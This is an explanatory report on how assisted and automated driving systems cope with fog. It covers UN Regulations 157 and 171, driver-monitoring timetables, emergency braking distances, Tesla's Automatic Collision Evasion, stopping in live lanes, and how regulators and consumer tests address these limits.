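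Regulators in Europe, by contrast, have been loosening requirements on drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, records adopted amendments that let a system skip requests to put hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal from April to allow this on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. In January 2026 a UN working party also endorsed rules that let a Level 2 car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council, which considers the technology risky, says in its article *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that drivers could have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's delegate welcomed better driver monitoring in the draft but worried that such systems would come too close to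 automated driving.

The argument for hands-off systems is that a camera watching the eyes can replace a sensor in the wheel. In its 2024 text, UNECE requires both kinds of monitoring and sets a timetable for a driver who looks away:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 145 m |
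| 8 s | Escalated the request with sound or vibration | 232 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take direct control | 378 m |
| 18 s | Begun bringing the car to a safe stop | 523 m |

These are the latest times the rules allow. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road, and the system must have a way to handle repeated short glances away.

The timetable should catch a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a phone, but it is far too slow to guarantee readiness for an obstacle that appears 3.4 seconds away. A designer could tighten it in fog, for instance by cutting the first limit from five seconds to two. This would have little downside if fog is rare, although the car would first have to recognise the fog. A shorter limit still would not catch a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring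 systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

### Braking without waiting for the driver

Automatic emergency braking handles the last step of the sequence, braking the car if a sensor detects the lorry, whether or not the driver has noticed it. With a response time of half a second, a car at 65 mph stops in about 75 metres on a dry road, or 99 metres if damp limits braking to 5 m/s². It would therefore stop before reaching a lorry detected 100 metres ahead, though with only one metre to spare on the damp road.

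That result depends on braking as soon as the sensors detect the lorry, and emergency systems often wait longer. Early braking causes more false alarms and can interfere with a driver who was about to steer round the obstacle. If a system brakes fully only 1.5 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 65 mph has 44 metres left and, on a dry road, hits the lorry at about 34 mph. By then it has lost nearly three-quarters of its kinetic energy, so the crash would be much less severe.

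Regulation 157 sets an earlier trigger for Level 3. The system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre once it can no longer avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a car approaching a stationary lorry at 65 mph, that point is about 84 metres from the lorry, which leaves enough room to stop on a dry road. Level 2 cars approved under Regulation 171 must also have emergency braking, and the driver assistance system may not suppress it.

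Neither regulation requires radar for this. Adding it would help most in fog, where a camera-based system can miss a vehicle during normal driving and then miss it again when it should brake. The main cost is the extra hardware.

Fog can also make detection intermittent. *Collision Avoidance Assist*, part of Tesla's owner's manual, states that emergency braking works between about 5 and 200 km/h and stops if the car no longer detects the obstacle. This is sensible when a pedestrian has stepped back onto the pavement, but if a camera detects a lorry in fog and then loses it, the same rule could end the braking while the lorry is still there. Tesla could reduce this danger by making the software retain recent detections for longer when visibility is poor, though this would cause some unnecessary braking.

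### When the car takes control from the driver

In September 2026, Tesla began to release a feature called Automatic Collision Evasion, which reverses the usual handoff. It can switch FSD on while a person is driving. According to Teslarati (2026), Tesla's release notes describe two triggers:

- The car detects an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent. FSD can then steer, brake or accelerate around the hazard.
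- The driver seems inattentive, for example while reaching into the back seat, or appears to have switched FSD off by accident.

The first trigger works only on highways at speeds below 85 mph, and only if the car detects no pedestrian, cyclist or slippery surface. The whole feature needs Tesla's HW4 hardware and a paid version of FSD, with both FSD and automatic emergency braking switched on.

The second trigger could have prevented some of the Autopilot crashes in which drivers seem to have cancelled the automated steering by accident, but there is little evidence so far of how well it works. Teslarati describes an owner's video in which FSD switched itself back on as the car was about to hit a kerb. The owner wrote that it "worked flawlessly", but one video doesn't show how often the feature fails or acts when it shouldn't.

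In fog, the feature has the same weakness as the system it switches on. Gear Live (2026) quotes Tesla's notes as saying that it can activate "when an imminent collision is detected", so if the cameras don't detect the lorry, nothing triggers the evasion. Because the first trigger is for manual driving, it adds little in a crash like those NHTSA is investigating, where FSD was already on and had failed to recognise what was ahead. Fog also often leaves the road damp, and Tesla's description doesn't make clear how wet a surface has to be to count as slippery.

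Swerving in fog has a further risk, because the car may not be able to detect whether the next lane stays clear. To override the manoeuvre, the driver must turn the wheel with deliberate force, since the accelerator has no effect and light braking doesn't cancel it. Tesla's ordinary emergency braking, by contrast, ends if the driver accelerates hard or presses and releases the brake. Designers have a good reason to ignore weak inputs from a startled driver. But a driver in fog who sees a hazard that the cameras have missed will probably brake first, and might brake too gently to regain control.

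Once the danger has passed, the car chimes to hand control back. The driver then has to take over again, possibly at speed and in a different lane, only moments after the car took control.

Electrek points out that a false alarm that makes a car steer is riskier than one that makes it brake. It adds that Tesla hasn't said how the software chooses between braking and steering, or whether owners can turn the feature off. NHTSA found little hazard in unexpected braking, which had drawn hundreds of complaints according to Notebookcheck, but that finding can't be applied to unwanted swerves.

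### The danger of stopping in a live lane

If the driver never responds, the last safeguard is the minimal risk manoeuvre. Under Regulation 157, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². It must not move off again without the driver's input, and the driver can't use the system again until the car has been restarted.

Stopping this way from 65 mph takes about 106 metres and 7 seconds. If the car hasn't slowed during the ten seconds of the transition demand, it travels roughly 400 metres from the start of the demand to a standstill. UNECE allows an immediate manoeuvre only for severe failures, so a system that meets fog has to remain able to drive for those 400 metres. A camera-only car that had completely lost sight of the road could not do this safely. The designer has to make the system issue the transition demand while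 the sensors still have some range, or fit sensors that keep working in fog.

Where the car stops can matter as much as whether it stops, because a stationary car in the lane puts the next driver in the same position as the driver who comes upon the lorry. At 65 mph with 100 metres of visibility, even a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds on a dry road would narrowly fail to stop. Hazard lights make the car visible from farther away in fog, but they may be hard to see in glare, and they don't help if the next driver is looking at a phone.

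For this reason, UNECE lets a Level 3 system exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so it can reach a hard shoulder or a slower lane. The system must choose the least risky stopping place available. If it cannot leave its lane safely, it may stop in the lane.

Fog also makes it harder to leave the lane, because the car has to check for traffic behind. If the sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the regulation sensibly requires the system to assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond their range. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car that has slowed to 80 km/h must allow for a vehicle approaching at 160 km/h before it moves into a slower lane, so its sensors need to cover roughly 80 to 90 metres behind. For a hard shoulder, the assumed speed is only 80 km/h, and about 11 metres is enough. A car with poor rear vision in fog could therefore legally move onto the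 shoulder when it couldn't enter another traffic lane.

Moving slowly is often better than stopping. If the car continues at 30 mph, the driver behind needs about 41 metres to match its speed, compared with 104 metres to stop. Regulation 157 allows this before the manoeuvre begins, since it lists lower speed among the acceptable responses to poor visibility. But a system that can see only a few metres can't continue safely at any useful speed, and a car moving at walking pace is almost as dangerous to following traffic as a parked one.

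Level 2 cars approved under Regulation 171 must also be able to stop themselves, but this stop follows warnings about attention that the driver has ignored. That sequence does not stop the car if the cameras are blinded while the driver is facing the road with both hands on the wheel.

### Approval before sale and investigation afterwards

The two UN regulations differ most in what they require of a system that can't recognise fog. At Level 3, the system must have a strategy to detect and compensate for any conditions that shorten its sensing range. At Level 2, it must "aim to detect" its limits, wording that UNECE says it uses for requirements a system can't always fulfil. The manufacturer must list any limits the system can't detect and persuade the approval authority that the system is safe despite them. The Level 2 regulation's guidance includes fog and mist among the conditions to consider.

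A manufacturer might argue that an attentive driver can see fog and will take over. That is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it relies on driver supervision, which often fails in practice. The rule's strictness depends largely on whether the authority accepts such an argument. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the system was tested in fog, because the track tests take place in conditions that allow it to switch on, and the manufacturer can cover other conditions with documents.

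Even so, before a Level 3 car can be approved under Regulation 157 and go on sale, its maker must tell a European authority how far the system can detect objects in good conditions and how it copes when that range falls. NHTSA has had to request such information from Tesla years after the cars went on sale. The regulation also requires the car to record each transition demand, the reason for it and any minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a record from Rimrock could have shown whether FSD asked the driver to take over, though the regulation allows the recorded time to be off by a second.

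American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system must perform in fog. NHTSA can seek a recall once it has evidence of a safety defect. This approach lets new features reach drivers sooner, and it lets regulators examine what happens on real roads, including failures that no approval test anticipated. But crashes usually have to happen before NHTSA acts. Almost three years after the death at Rimrock, the agency had not decided whether FSD has a defect.

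China has moved towards rules set in advance. In April 2025, weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash, its industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what driver assistance can do. That September it published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, which would require track and road tests and set minimum requirements for driver monitoring from 2027. Regulation 171 also prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do. In the United States, NHTSA has had to ask Tesla about its public claims one by one.

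Newer UN rules won't close the gap for Level 2. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted common safety requirements for automated driving systems, and a shared way of testing them, in June 2026. The resulting regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is for systems that do the whole driving task, so a car whose driver must supervise stays under Regulation 171.

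### What consumer tests leave out

Independent ratings could reward carmakers for coping with fog, but the best-known programmes have mostly not tested for it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, also rates emergency braking. Its 2023 test procedure for car-to-car collisions required more than a kilometre of visibility, which by definition excludes fog, and ruled out driving towards or away from direct sun. These conditions make results comparable between cars, but a high score is little evidence of how well a car brakes in fog or glare.

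IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. It examines driver monitoring, alerts and what the car does if the driver stops responding, and it rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor. Better safeguards would help in fog, but the ratings don't measure whether a car's sensors work in fog or whether the system detects when they don't.

In 2021, AAA tested emergency braking in simulated rain. At 35 mph, the cars hit a stationary target in a third of the runs. The result shows how much performance can depend on the weather, although rain is a different problem from fog and 35 mph is far below motorway speed.

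The best-known fog test is informal. In March 2025 the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a child-sized dummy in artificial fog. The Tesla hit it, while a car with lidar stopped. The lidar's manufacturer had supplied the second car, and Rober didn't test FSD, so the test is poor evidence about the systems now on sale. A fair version would need several cars, repeated runs, a measured fog density and a record of when each car first warned its driver.
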